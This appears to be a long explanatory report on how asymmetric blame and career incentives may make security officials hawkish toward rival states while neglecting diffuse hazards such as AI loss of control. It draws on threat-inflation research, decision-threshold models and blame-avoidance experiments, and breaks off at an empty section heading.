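# Blame, career incentives and hawkishness in security agencies

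## The claim that officials are punished for softness but not for neglect

Many scholars and former officials think that the career and appointed officials in a state's defence, intelligence, diplomatic and homeland-security agencies face lopsided incentives. An official can lose a career for underrating a hostile state, but usually keeps the job after overrating one or overlooking a danger that no enemy causes, such as a slow environmental change or an unproven technology. If that is right, agencies will tend to favour confrontation with rivals and neglect hazards that no rival causes, even where the evidence points the other way.

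Most writing on the subject concerns the Cold War, terrorism and the 2003 Iraq war, but advanced AI is a newer case. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, and loss of control occurs when people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Either can happen without a hostile state. But an agency that considers these risks must also consider what happens if a rival builds stronger systems first, and lopsided incentives would push it to focus on the rival.

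### Two errors and two kinds of danger

A miss is discounting a danger that turns out to be real, and a false alarm is acting against one that turns out to be absent or minor. When a householder hears glass break at night, going back to sleep is a miss if there is a burglar, and calling the police is a false alarm if it was the neighbour's cat. Dangers from rival states tend to resemble the burglary, with a culprit, a date, and somebody who should have been paying attention.

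A diffuse hazard is a danger with no hostile actor, no fixed date and no single responsible agency. A householder who sees a damp stain can ignore it until the joists rot (a miss) or tear up a floor that proves sound (a false alarm). But rot takes years, so the house may have had three owners by the time the floor gives way, and each can blame the others.

The claim is that officials are punished heavily for missing a threat from a rival state, but only lightly for raising a false alarm about one or for missing a diffuse hazard. Punishment here means damage to the official's own promotion prospects, reputation or employment, not harm to the country, which for a false alarm about a rival can include a war. An official who fears a miss far more than a false alarm will give warning at a lower probability of danger than a neutral judge would, even if the official is honest.

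Each part of the claim can be true without the others. If officials were also punished heavily for false alarms about a rival, they would probably become timid and word their warnings very carefully, rather than become hawkish. The claim also doesn't cover false alarms about diffuse hazards. An official whose colleagues mock him for predicting a flood that never came has a reason to keep quiet next time, which is worse than having no reason to speak.

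"Hawkish" means favouring confrontation with a rival state, and "dovish" means favouring accommodation and negotiation. Neither word is a verdict on who is right.

### Who can punish whom

In the United States, the president appoints the top officials, including cabinet secretaries, their deputies, the heads of the intelligence agencies and many ambassadors. The Senate confirms the most senior of them, the president can dismiss them at will, and most leave when the president does. Career officials (civil servants, intelligence analysts, diplomats and military officers) work under them and stay on from one administration to the next. Supervisors and boards of older colleagues decide whether career officials are promoted. Agencies have normally had to give grounds for dismissing a career civil servant, who could then appeal. Intelligence officers have weaker protection, and politicians still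 disagree about how much protection career officials should have.

An agency can also punish officials less visibly, by suspending or withdrawing the security clearances it grants them. Nearly all of these jobs require a clearance, which is the permission to read classified material, so an analyst who loses it can do very little of the work. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears civil servants' appeals may not review the merits of such a decision.

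An appointee has to worry about the president, the Senate and the newspapers, while a mid-level analyst has to worry about a supervisor and a personnel file. Research on the politics of threat mostly concerns politicians and appointees. Whether analysts face the same pressures is a separate question, but writers on the subject often generalize from one group to the other.

### Research on threat inflation

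Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. The political scientists Thrall and Cramer, who edited the collection *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear* (2009), measure it against what disinterested analysis would justify. True statements can inflate a threat. In a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, Benjamin Friedman imagines someone who warns skiers on a gentle New Hampshire slope about avalanches by citing deaths in the Canadian Rockies. The deaths are real, but citing them misleads the skiers about their own risk.

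The standard case is the American debate of 2002–03 about invading Iraq. Many theorists of democracy had expected open debate, which they called the marketplace of ideas, to weed out bad arguments for war, since voters bear the burden of war and have reason to check the arguments. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Chaim Kaufmann (2004) asked why this had failed. He gave four signs that distinguish threat inflation from ordinary caution: claims that disinterested experts would find implausible; worst-case assertions on several largely unrelated questions; a lower standard of proof for alarming intelligence than for reassuring intelligence; and circular reasoning, as when officials inferred Iraq's weapons from Saddam Hussein's intentions and his intentions from the weapons. He concluded that the Bush administration's case for war showed all four.

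He then gave five reasons for its success. The administration changed the question from containing Iraq within its region to deterring an attack on America. It controlled which intelligence came out, releasing part of an official estimate in October 2002 while keeping forty caveats and dissents secret. The presidency carried more authority than its critics did. The press, outside experts and the opposition failed to push back. Finally, the attacks of 11 September 2001 had left the public frightened.

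Fear of seeming soft helps to explain why opposition to the case for war with Iraq was weak. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings between July and October 2002, and by Kaufmann's count none questioned the claims about Hussein's intentions or the supposed nuclear threat. He thought politicians could not risk looking soft on national security.

That is evidence about Congress. On the agencies his article points somewhere else. The State Department's intelligence bureau had put in writing that Iraq's aluminium tubes were not meant for nuclear use. Alan Foley, a weapons expert at the CIA, told a White House aide that a story about uranium from Niger was not credible. In Kaufmann's telling, the demand for alarm came down from appointees, and career analysts resisted it with mixed success. (He wrote before the main official inquiries had reported, and he put none of the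 error down to the agencies themselves, a view that those inquiries did not share.)

Kaufmann's polling figures are mixed on whether the public punished those who raised the false alarm about Iraq's weapons. Approval of President Bush's conduct of the war fell from 71 percent in March 2003 to between 41 and 46 percent in April 2004. But Kaufmann attributed the fall to casualties and continued fighting, not to anger over the warnings, and in early 2004 most Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. He cautioned that nobody can predict the future from one case, although four of the five causes he identified are permanent features of American politics.

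Other scholars have disputed Kaufmann's account. *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005) offered competing explanations of the episode. Jane Cramer's *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) argued that neither executive power nor public fear after 11 September explains it. Christopher Preble and John Glaser summarise her alternative in a Cato Institute study, writing that norms of militarised patriotism led Democrats to support the case for war despite their own doubts. If Cramer is right, the penalty for looking soft explains more of the episode than Kaufmann allowed.

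The journalist James Fallows, whom John Mueller quotes at length in *Public opinion as a driver of the national security state* (2023), argues that politicians face a one-way incentive on terrorism. Nobody can prove a politician wrong for backing more counterterrorism measures, because people can take a lack of attacks as evidence that the measures worked and an attack as evidence that the country needs more of them. A politician who wants fewer measures takes the blame for every later attack and can never be proved right.

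Mueller thinks that officials respond to public fear more than they create it. The share of Americans who named terrorism as the country's most important problem rose from zero the day before the 2001 attacks to 46 percent the day after. He estimates that an American's chance of being killed by a terrorist is 1 in 4 million a year, and that domestic counterterrorism, which has cost well over $2 trillion, would justify its cost only if it had stopped about three attacks on the scale of 11 September every four years. President Obama reminded his staff that falls in bathtubs kill more Americans than terrorists do, but his advisers reportedly fought to stop him from campaigning publicly on the point.

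But Mueller also doubts that the politicians' fear is justified. He struggles to name any official who has lost their job over a terrorist attack. President Bush's approval ratings soared after 11 September. Britain, Canada and Australia spend proportionately less than half as much on homeland security as the United States, and their politicians do not seem to suffer for it. In 1985, bombers destroyed an Air India flight from Canada, killing 329 people. Relative to population, Canada's loss was about as large as America's in 2001, but Canada did not declare a war on terror.

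This counts against the claim but doesn't refute it, and it comes from a writer who accepts much of the rest of the claim. The American officials who kept their posts after the shootings at Fort Hood, San Bernardino and Orlando had overseen enormous counterterrorism programmes, so their survival shows little about what would have happened to an official who had argued for cutting those programmes. Also, an imagined penalty can change behaviour as much as a real one, provided that nobody tests whether it exists.

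### Power, interests and neglected hazards

Friedman attributes threat inflation to American power. The United States is rich, well armed and far from its enemies, so a mistaken foreign policy costs most Americans only a little more in tax or debt, and few of them have reason to study the threats and object. The agencies, contractors and congressional districts that benefit from the policy have every reason to promote it. Friedman uses the same reasoning to predict how the government will respond to different dangers. He expects an expensive and aggressive response where it would benefit a few people greatly and cost everybody a little. He expects little action where a response would hurt a few people greatly and benefit everybody a little, and indifference where nobody has a concentrated stake. This is the closest this literature comes to explaining why diffuse hazards are neglected, and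 the explanation does not depend on blame.

Friedman also argues that the people who perform an agency's central task are promoted to run it, and that they are unlikely to sideline themselves and their protégés for a new mission. The agency therefore plays up the dangers that suit its existing staff and neglects those that would require a different kind of organisation. Friedman says the Drug Enforcement Administration exists because the FBI was reluctant to pursue drug criminals.

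Preble and Glaser write that many people in the security bureaucracy want above all to avoid blame if disaster strikes, and that one way to do so is to warn loudly and act against even unlikely threats. They assert this but do not test it. Blame avoidance alone also cannot explain why the warnings cluster around rivals, because an official who protects himself by warning about everything should warn about diffuse hazards as well.

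Mueller's polling suggests that fear of terrorism lasts longer when the enemy is foreign. After an American bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 and killed 168 people, over 40 percent of the public worried about becoming a victim of terrorism, and the figure then declined considerably. After the foreign attacks of 2001, it spiked at about 60 percent, fell to about 40 percent within months and was still roughly there in 2021. But officials do not neglect every hazard that lacks a foreign enemy. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported in 2010 that the Department of Homeland Security's models for natural hazards were close to the state of the art, while it could find no adequate risk analysis behind the department's spending on counterterrorism.

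Several of these writers want a more restrained foreign policy. Friedman, Preble and Glaser wrote for the Cato Institute, which has long argued for fewer military commitments, and Mueller holds a post there. That does not make them wrong, but the definition of threat inflation depends on what a "disinterested" analyst would conclude, and a writer who already thinks the United States is very safe will count more warnings as inflated. The literature also focuses on threats that were exaggerated, and Preble and Glaser give only one sentence to Europe's slowness to see the danger of Hitler.

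Some support comes from outside that camp. In *War in Iraq*, Freedman (2004) wrote of "a long tradition of overstatement" in preparing the public for sacrifice. *Hawks Become Us*, using surveys in the United States, China and Russia, links hawkish attitudes to the feeling that one's own state is the stronger. This fits Friedman's emphasis on power, although the mechanism is psychological rather than a matter of who bears the burden.

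### Rival explanations

Suppose that security officials do lean hawkish. Blame is one possible reason, and the evidence has to separate it from at least four others.

Officials may be hawkish because the threat is real. Thrall and Cramer's collection covers realism, the view that states respond to one another's power, as well as explanations from domestic politics, psychology and constructivism, the view that shared ideas shape what people regard as a threat. If realism explains the hawkishness, warnings about a rival should rise and fall with the rival's strength and conduct, and should come true about as often as officials implied they would.

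Alternatively, hawkish people may choose these careers. Friedman observes that people who study weapons for a living are more likely than others to believe in using them, much as environmental analysts are usually environmentalists. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, collected records of 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 and estimated the hawkishness of 1,134 participants from their biographies. The more hawks dominated a group, the more likely the president was to choose conflict, and the position an adviser held did not account for their views. So personal disposition matters, but the biographies include professional experience, which makes it hard to tell whether advisers were hawkish before their careers or became so during them. If hawkish people choose these careers,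 recruits should be hawkish on their first day, before anyone could have punished them.

Human judgement may lean hawkish in everyone. Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, found that nearly all the errors psychologists have documented favour the hawk's side of an argument. In one experiment, people who read essays for or against Fidel Castro took them as evidence of the writers' real opinions, even after learning that the writers had not chosen their side. People who judge a rival state this way attribute its hostile acts to its character, and if they already distrust it, they attribute its friendly acts to pressure, so both kinds of act seem to prove the hawk right. Kahneman and Renshon concede that the experiments did not involve conflict, that they cannot prove a bias affected any given decision, and that more suspicion of Hitler in the 1930s would have been correct. If they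 are right about the biases, people with no security career to protect should also lean hawkish.

Officials may also be hawkish because leaders and voters want toughness. An analyst who tells a hawkish president what he hopes to hear may be seeking favour rather than avoiding blame, and if so should soften under a dovish successor. Jost and colleagues found that the hawkishness of advisory groups did not merely mirror the president's, which is evidence against the strongest version of this explanation for senior advisers. The explanation also overlaps with the blame account, because public demand for toughness would be the reason officials are punished for softness. The two differ on whether officials believe what they say. Officials who share the public's view would express it without any threat, while those who fear the public would say one thing in private and another on the record. Surveys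 of China specialists are therefore relevant to the dispute.

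## How unequal blame changes an official's decision

A small model of the decision shows how fear of blame could make an official quick to warn about a rival state but slow to warn about a diffuse hazard.

### The decision threshold

Suppose an official has read the evidence on some danger and puts the probability that it is real at *p*. He can warn his superiors or keep quiet. If he keeps quiet and the danger is real, he suffers a personal loss *M* for the miss. If he warns and the danger is absent, he suffers a personal loss *F* for the false alarm. He loses nothing if he is right.

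On average, then, silence costs him *pM* and a warning costs him (1 − *p*)*F*. He does better by warning whenever *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The fraction on the right is his decision threshold, the probability of danger above which he prefers to warn. It is 50 percent when the two errors are equally bad for him, and it falls as misses become worse. *On the (Mis-)Use of Information for Public Debate* (Patacconi and Vikander, 2013) uses the same formula in a model of politicised intelligence. In the model, the public supports a policy such as a war once the probability that the country needs it exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the loss from fighting an unneeded war, divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from not fighting a needed one.

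The threshold depends only on the ratio of *M* to *F*, so an agency that punishes both errors ten times as harshly does not change it. But if the official can also hedge his report so thoroughly that nobody can hold it against him, harsher penalties make him hedge more often. If the penalty is 0.5 for hedging whatever happens, 1 for a false alarm and 3 for a miss, he will hedge when the probability of danger is between about 17 and 50 percent. If the penalties for both errors rise tenfold, he will hedge when it is between about 2 and 95 percent.

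### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a false alarm does the public 1 unit of harm and a miss does 3. The public would then want a warning whenever the probability of danger is above 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent.

Suppose an official who covers a rival state also loses 1 unit from a false alarm, but loses 19 from a miss, because colleagues forgive an analyst who worried too much and investigators look for the one who worried too little. His threshold for warning is 1/20, or 5 percent. If the evidence supports a 15 percent chance of danger, he warns, although the public loses 0.85 units on average from a warning and would lose only 0.45 from silence. He has read the evidence correctly and needn't be lying; he warns because he has more to lose from a miss than the public does.

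The same official might instead face a diffuse hazard, such as a slow-growing fault in equipment that several agencies share. The penalty for a miss is still 19, but he suffers it only if the harm arrives while he is in post and somebody traces it to his silence. Assume the chance of the first is 0.15, which would fit an official who serves three years and a hazard equally likely to strike at any time in the next twenty, and the chance of attribution is 0.10. His expected penalty for a miss is then 19 × 0.15 × 0.10, or 0.285, so he warns only if the probability of danger is above 1/1.285, about 78 percent. At 50 percent he keeps quiet, although silence then does the public 1.5 units of harm on average and a warning only 0.5.

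So an official whose honesty and attitude to risk stay the same warns too readily about the rival and too rarely about the hazard. Blame avoidance can therefore explain why warnings cluster around rivals, provided that failures to warn about rivals come to light sooner, and are easier to blame on someone, than failures to warn about hazards.

### Tenure and attribution

In the next table, only the two chances vary. The loss from a false alarm stays at 1, and the full loss from a miss stays at 19.

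| Chance that the harm arrives during his tenure | Chance that somebody traces it to him | Expected cost of a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.285 | 78% |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 64% |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 64% |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 34% |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 2.85 | 26% |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 3.04 | 25% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 19.00 | 5% |

The chance that an official is still in post when the harm arrives is multiplied by the chance that investigators identify them, so doubling either has the same effect. Attribution matters more in this example only because it starts lower and so can rise further. An official who will certainly still be in post has a threshold of 34 percent, and one whom investigators will certainly identify has a threshold of 26 percent, both above the public's 25 percent. Raising both chances to 0.40 lowers the threshold slightly more than making either one certain.

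Attribution is probably easier to change than tenure. An agency can name one official as responsible for a hazard and keep a record of the advice given, but it can hardly keep that official in the same post for twenty years. Tenure and attribution also vary with the kind of official. An appointee who leaves with the president has a short tenure. A career official may well still be in government when the harm arrives, but may have changed posts several times by then, and colleagues may no longer remember who gave the advice.

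The same discount applies to credit. In *It's Smart Politics to Exaggerate Terrorist Threats*, the security technologist Schneier (2013) points out that a politician who prepares for a danger gets nothing if he has left office by the time he is proved right, since his successor takes the credit. He also argues that voters punish a failure to stop a repeat of the last attack more than a failure to anticipate the next one. If so, blame depends partly on precedent, because once a danger has done harm, people know who should have been watching for it.

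In Schneier's example of terrorist watch lists, agents have every reason to add a name and none to remove one. An innocent traveller who misses a flight can do almost nothing to the agent who listed him, so *F* is close to zero, and the threshold is too.

The arithmetic is the same whether or not there is an enemy. A rival's gradual military build-up may take longer to do harm than most officials stay in a post, and dozens of analysts will have helped assess it. If an official has a 0.5 chance of still being in the post when the harm comes, and a 0.5 chance of then being blamed, the threshold for warning about the build-up is about 17 percent rather than 5 percent. An inspector who certifies that a particular dam is safe has a strong reason to warn early, even though no foreign enemy is involved. If the blame account is right, agencies should be quicker to warn about sudden dangers that one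 named official is responsible for judging than about slow ones where that responsibility is shared, even when both come from the same rival.

The example keeps *F*, the official's personal penalty for a false alarm, at 1 for the diffuse hazard. This is questionable because nobody can easily prove that a warning about the next fifty years was false, so perhaps *F* should be discounted as well. If *F* fell below about 0.095, the official would warn about the hazard more readily than the public wanted. The neglect result therefore depends on warnings bringing some penalty early, through ridicule, a wasted budget or a quarrel with another department, while silence brings one only later, if ever.

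### Where the penalties come from

An employer can create these penalties without wishing to punish anybody. In a model published in 1999, the economist Bengt Holmström assumed that neither a manager nor his employers know how able the manager is. The employers see his results, which reflect ability, effort and luck, and pay him according to the ability they infer. Holmström found that such a manager works hard even without a bonus, because good results improve his reputation. The employers expect this effort and allow for it when they judge his ability, so a manager who slacked off would look less able than he was. The incentive weakens as his record lengthens, because each new result changes the employers' estimate less. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some mathematical errors in the model and found that its results still held qualitatively.

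Holmström's model is about how hard managers choose to work, but its reasoning also applies to officials deciding whether to warn. A miss hurts an official to the extent that it lowers other people's estimate of his judgement. It should hurt most early in a career, when the record is short, and least when everyone in the field made the same miss, because a shared mistake is weak evidence of any one person's ability. An official who worries about his reputation therefore has a reason to stay close to the consensus, whether or not it is hawkish.

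*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) gives another reason to conform. In its model, workers must put in effort to learn something useful, and supervisors evaluate them by opinion rather than by an objective measure of output. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives a simple version of the model. A boss wants to know some number and has a rough estimate of it. An employee who works hard can get a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate. An employee with some idea of that estimate will then shade his answer towards it. Prendergast showed that firms may do better to give up incentive pay, and accept less effort, to keep their workers honest.

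Conformity to the boss's opinion produces hawkish advice only when the boss is hawkish. The model also implies that conformity should be worst when the truth comes out slowly or never, because the boss can then check the work only against his own opinion. This is usually the case with diffuse hazards.

Patacconi and Vikander cite the example of Curve Ball, the codename of an Iraqi informant who made up the main intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons. When an official who had interviewed him doubted his reliability, the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force replied that the war would happen regardless of what Curve Ball had said. An official commission reported in 2005 that analysts who pressed for a reassessment had to leave the agency's centre for weapons analysis. They suffered for doubting an alarm that turned out to be false, but the model so far includes no penalty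 for officials who are right not to raise an alarm.

Elected leaders face a similar problem with voters. In a 2001 paper on pandering, Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts modelled an incumbent who knows more than voters about which of two policies is better. Voters already favour one policy, and they want to keep a competent leader. An incumbent who is well ahead of the challenger can safely follow his own information. One in a closer race may choose the popular policy although he believes it is wrong, especially if voters won't see the results before the election. Under some conditions in the model, however, choosing the unpopular policy improves his chances of re-election.

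Kenneth Shotts and Scott Ashworth later described the voters' rule in such models as an asymmetric burden of proof, as Snyder (2011) recounts. Voters re-elect an incumbent who made the popular choice unless events prove him wrong, and one who made the unpopular choice only if events prove him right. As an invented example, suppose an incumbent is 80 percent sure that the unpopular policy is better, and there is a 30 percent chance that voters will find out which policy is better before the election. He has a 76 percent chance of keeping his job if he chooses the popular policy and a 24 percent chance if he chooses the one he thinks is right. The chance of voters finding out would have to exceed 62.5 percent before following his own judgment gave him the better chance of re-election.

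Snyder gives the example of Earl Warren, the governor of California. In 1950, facing a difficult re-election campaign and a public frightened of communism, Warren championed a law that required all state employees to swear they were not communists. Seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for university staff. Shotts argues from Warren's later writings that he knew the law was likely to be ineffective. The case shows how fear of looking soft can influence a politician, but a career analyst answers to a supervisor who may know much more than a voter does.

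Leaders can also shape the agencies that advise them. In Patacconi and Vikander's model, the government gains privately from acting and suffers a penalty if the public doesn't support its choice. Suppose the losses from the two mistakes add up to 1, with a mistaken war accounting for 0.6, and that the private gain is 0.2 and the penalty 0.1. The public then favours war only if the probability that it is warranted is at least 60 percent. The government's threshold is 30 percent if the public favours war and 50 percent if it doesn't. The government may also appoint people who turn some reassuring evidence into alarming evidence but never the reverse.

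A reader who knows about this bias will discount the agency's alarms. Suppose there are two independent pieces of evidence, each right 80 percent of the time, about a danger that has a 50 percent chance of being real. If both are alarming and the agency is honest, the probability of danger is 94 percent. If the agency reports half of its reassuring evidence as alarming, the probability after two alarms is only 69 percent. After two reassuring reports, it is 6 percent in either case, because a biased agency has no motive to fake them. Patacconi and Vikander conclude that the public can sometimes gain from a politicised agency, because a government that distrusts its agency's alarms is less eager to act on them. This requires the government to remember how it got the evidence and not simply believe its own appointees.

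### When closer scrutiny makes advice worse

One possible remedy is to watch officials more closely and compare their advice with what happened. In a model the economist Andrea Prat published in 2005, seeing the consequences of an expert's actions always helps, but watching the actions themselves can backfire, because the expert may ignore useful private information in order to do what a capable expert would be expected to do.

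Fox and Van Weelden (2012), in *Costly transparency*, found that the benefit to an employer of seeing how an expert's decision turned out depends on the two possible errors being equally harmful. They assumed that the expert cares about his reputation. If the employer will see the outcome, the expert can become more likely to choose whichever action probably matches the facts. When one error is more harmful than the other, that can be the wrong action, and the employer can end up worse off.

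In the worked example, the public wants a warning once the chance of danger reaches 25 percent, but an official who wants to be right as often as possible will wait for 50 percent. At 40 percent he keeps quiet, and the public's average loss is 1.2 units, compared with 0.6 if he had given a warning. Fox and Van Weelden also found that when everyone already strongly expects one state of affairs, the employer should see either the expert's action or its consequences, but never both.

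Asking officials for a probability instead of a yes or no would help. Suppose the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An official who believes the probability is 40 percent then does best on average by saying 40 percent, and his superiors can apply whatever threshold suits the country. For much the same reason, *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) recommends accuracy measures that separate judgements of probability from judgements of value. But a forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, which may take decades for a diffuse hazard.

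Scrutiny can also fail to encourage prevention. *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2015) models an employer who decides whether to keep a policymaker after seeing only how things turned out, not the policymaker's ability or what he did to prepare. Prevention serves the employer best when a potential crisis would be catastrophic. But if the crisis is rare enough, the policymaker neglects prevention and works on things that will look good in the likely event that no crisis comes. He does this even though a crisis would happen during his tenure and count against him, so longer tenure and clearer attribution would not necessarily cure the neglect of rare disasters.

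### What the threshold model leaves out

In the model, an official's threshold depends on the penalties he expects. If he expects a penalty of 19 for a miss, his threshold is 5 percent, even if the actual penalty is only 3.

The model also takes the probability *p* as given, but officials may misjudge it. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, despite strong incentives to be accurate. An official who puts the probability at 30 percent when the evidence supports 10 percent will warn even if he cares only about the public's interests. Friedman found the same biases in the general public, so an official's false alarms are weak evidence that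 career incentives caused them.

The model also penalizes an official for a warning only if it proves false. In reality, he may have to fight for a place on the agenda or annoy a superior even when he is right. If every warning carries an added penalty *c*, the threshold becomes (*F* + *c*)/(*F* + *M*). A penalty of 2 raises the threshold from 5 to 15 percent for the official who covers the rival. With any penalty above 0.285, the official who covers the diffuse hazard never warns, even if he is certain that the danger is real.

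Something similar can happen to politicians. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, model voters who cannot observe politicians' motives. The model's rational voters know that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters, but re-elect them anyway and would punish them for spending more. Real voters may be less inclined to punish such spending, since *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* reports strong public support for prevention.

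Penalties and superiors' wishes also change. Tetlock and Mellers observe that politicians and the press blame intelligence agencies for false positives as well as false negatives. If a notorious false alarm raised *F* from 1 to 10 while *M* stayed at 19, the official's threshold would rise from 5 to about 34 percent, and he would go from warning too readily to warning too late. A new president may want reassurance where the last one wanted alarm. The penalty can also depend on who is speaking, as in Cukierman and Tommasi's model of why hawks can sometimes make peace more easily than doves.

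A low threshold can be the right one. If a miss would do the public 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the right threshold is 1 percent, and an official who waits for 5 percent warns too rarely. That can easily happen with catastrophes, because an agency can dismiss an official only once, while the country's losses have no such limit. But a false alarm that starts a war might do as much harm as the attack it was meant to prevent, and then the right threshold would be nearer 50 percent. A count of false alarms can't show which case applies, because even where 5 percent is the right threshold, nineteen out of twenty warnings given at that probability will be false.

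## What experiments and elections show about blame

The threshold model in the last section uses invented penalties. Researchers have tested whether people punish failure more than they reward success, and whether they are more lenient about failures to act. Their subjects include voters, councillors, members of parliament and a small group of intelligence agents. Most of this work concerns schools, floods and council services, and very little concerns rival states.

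### Avoiding blame

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians want to escape blame for unpopular actions more than they want credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters' negativity bias, the tendency to react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. Suppose a minister moves an army base, and its 1,000 jobs, from one town to another. If people in the first town are twice as likely as people in the second to change their vote over it, the minister loses more votes than the move wins, and would have done better to leave the base alone even if the new site suits the army.

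Weaver described eight strategies for avoiding blame. A politician can keep a painful question off the agenda, redefine it so that nobody seems to lose, or spend money to put off the loss. He can pass the decision to someone else, find a scapegoat, or join the popular side once it is clear which that is. He can also spread the blame among so many colleagues that nobody stands out, or give up his discretion, for instance by adopting an automatic rule. Giving up discretion means he loses credit as well as avoiding blame, and Weaver took politicians' willingness to do it as a sign of how much they fear blame.

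None of the eight is hawkish in itself. In a country tired of war, a politician who joins the popular side will favour negotiation.

Hood's *The Blame Game* sorts blame avoidance into three groups. One of them, presentation strategies, shapes how people see an event. In 1951, for example, American intelligence estimators called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Their chief, Sherman Kent, later found that they had meant anything from a 20 to an 80 percent chance. They may not have been protecting themselves, but such a vague phrase would have made them hard to blame whether or not the attack came.

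Agency strategies arrange who is responsible. A defence ministry that worries about a supplier's links to a rival state can ask the trade ministry to vet the firm, which makes the trade ministry responsible for anything the vetting misses. Policy strategies limit an official's exposure to blame through the way he does the work. An airport screener who searches every passenger the protocol picks out, and nobody else, can say he followed the protocol if a bomb gets through. Hood doesn't think all blame avoidance is harmful, because a quarrel over blame can establish who was responsible.

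Avoiding blame doesn't always work. In *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, Hood, Jennings and colleagues measured how officeholders' responses to exam failures in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002 affected the next day's blame in the press. They expected officeholders to deny the problem, then admit it but deny responsibility, and accept responsibility only at the end. The two cases only partly fitted that sequence. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, Miller and Reeves (2022) tested whether an elected executive does better by accepting responsibility for a crisis or by shifting it to others. Accepting it worked better because citizens thought more highly of the executive's leadership. The result probably doesn't extend to a mid-level analyst who volunteers for blame, because he has no public to impress.

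### Voters and failing public services

From 2002, inspectors gave each of the larger English councils a single published grade for its overall performance. In *Public management at the ballot box*, James and John (2007) found that parties in power at councils with the worst grade lost a substantial share of the vote at the next local elections, but those at councils with the best grade made no matching gain.

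In *Democracy and Government Performance*, Boyne, James and colleagues followed English councils from 2001 to 2007, controlling for the previous vote, the local economy and whether the council's ruling party also governed nationally. They too found that low performance lost votes, while excellent performance won no more than mediocre performance. This is the lopsidedness Weaver described, although voters who simply expect competent services would behave the same way. A councillor who understands this pattern will concentrate on avoiding low performance.

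Whether voters punish officials for poor results depends on whether they are paying attention. Berry and Howell (2007), in *Accountability and Local Elections*, found that American voters turned against school board members when test scores fell, but only while the press was covering the subject. In the 2002 and 2004 elections, after the press had moved on to other subjects, scores made no difference. Payson (2017), in *When Are Local Incumbents Held Accountable for Government Performance*, found that academic performance mattered less to re-election when the presidency wasn't on the ballot. Turnout in school board elections dropped from about 32 percent in presidential years to under 15 percent in years with no national election.

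Voters also do not always punish politicians for bad news. In a field experiment in Mexico, Larreguy, Marshall and colleagues (2022) told voters before municipal elections how their mayors had misspent public money. Where voters already thought their mayor was dishonest, the news could do him little harm, and EGAP's *The Effect of Incumbent Malfeasance Revelations* notes that some voters may have learned that he was less corrupt than they had thought. Dunning and colleagues (2019) pooled this trial with similar ones in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Uganda and found no average effect on votes.

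Later research has cast doubt on a famous finding about unfair blame. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that New Jersey beach towns punished Woodrow Wilson in the 1916 election for shark attacks that summer. Fowler and Hall (2018) examined fatal shark attacks across American history and found little evidence that presidents lost votes because of them.

Even where a disaster moves votes, voters may be reasoning well. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2023), in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, point out that events outside a politician's control can give voters a chance to learn about him. For example, voters find out whether the mayor maintained the levees only when there is a flood. Rational voters could therefore still leave most neglect of diffuse hazards unpunished, because most of the time nothing has happened to reveal it.

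### Politicians, managers and intelligence agents

An agency head answers to politicians, so it matters whether politicians share the bias. Nielsen and Moynihan (2017) ran a survey experiment with Danish local politicians, giving some of them performance data on schools and asking how responsible the school's head was for the results. The data made them hold the head more responsible only when the results were poor. A head therefore gets less credit for good results than blame for bad ones.

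Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of ordinary citizens. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors. They were more likely to persist with a failing policy in which they had already invested, and more likely to keep the option labelled as the status quo. Their willingness to take risks also depended heavily on whether the outcomes were described as gains or losses. Bellé, Cantarelli and Belardinelli (2018) found similar effects among public employees in Italy.

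Reyna and colleagues (2014) gave American intelligence agents, students and other adults thirty choices between a certain result and a gamble, many of them about human lives. A typical problem of this kind offers a choice between saving 200 out of 600 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. People tend to take the certain option, but when it is worded as "400 people will die", they tend to gamble. The agents switched more than the students did and were more confident in their answers.

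The experiment is some evidence that professional experience does not remove the special weight people give to losses. But the sample of agents was small, and the losses were hypothetical deaths of strangers. The agents had no promotion at stake and no superior to fear, so the experiment can't show how they would respond to blame.

### Relief and preparedness

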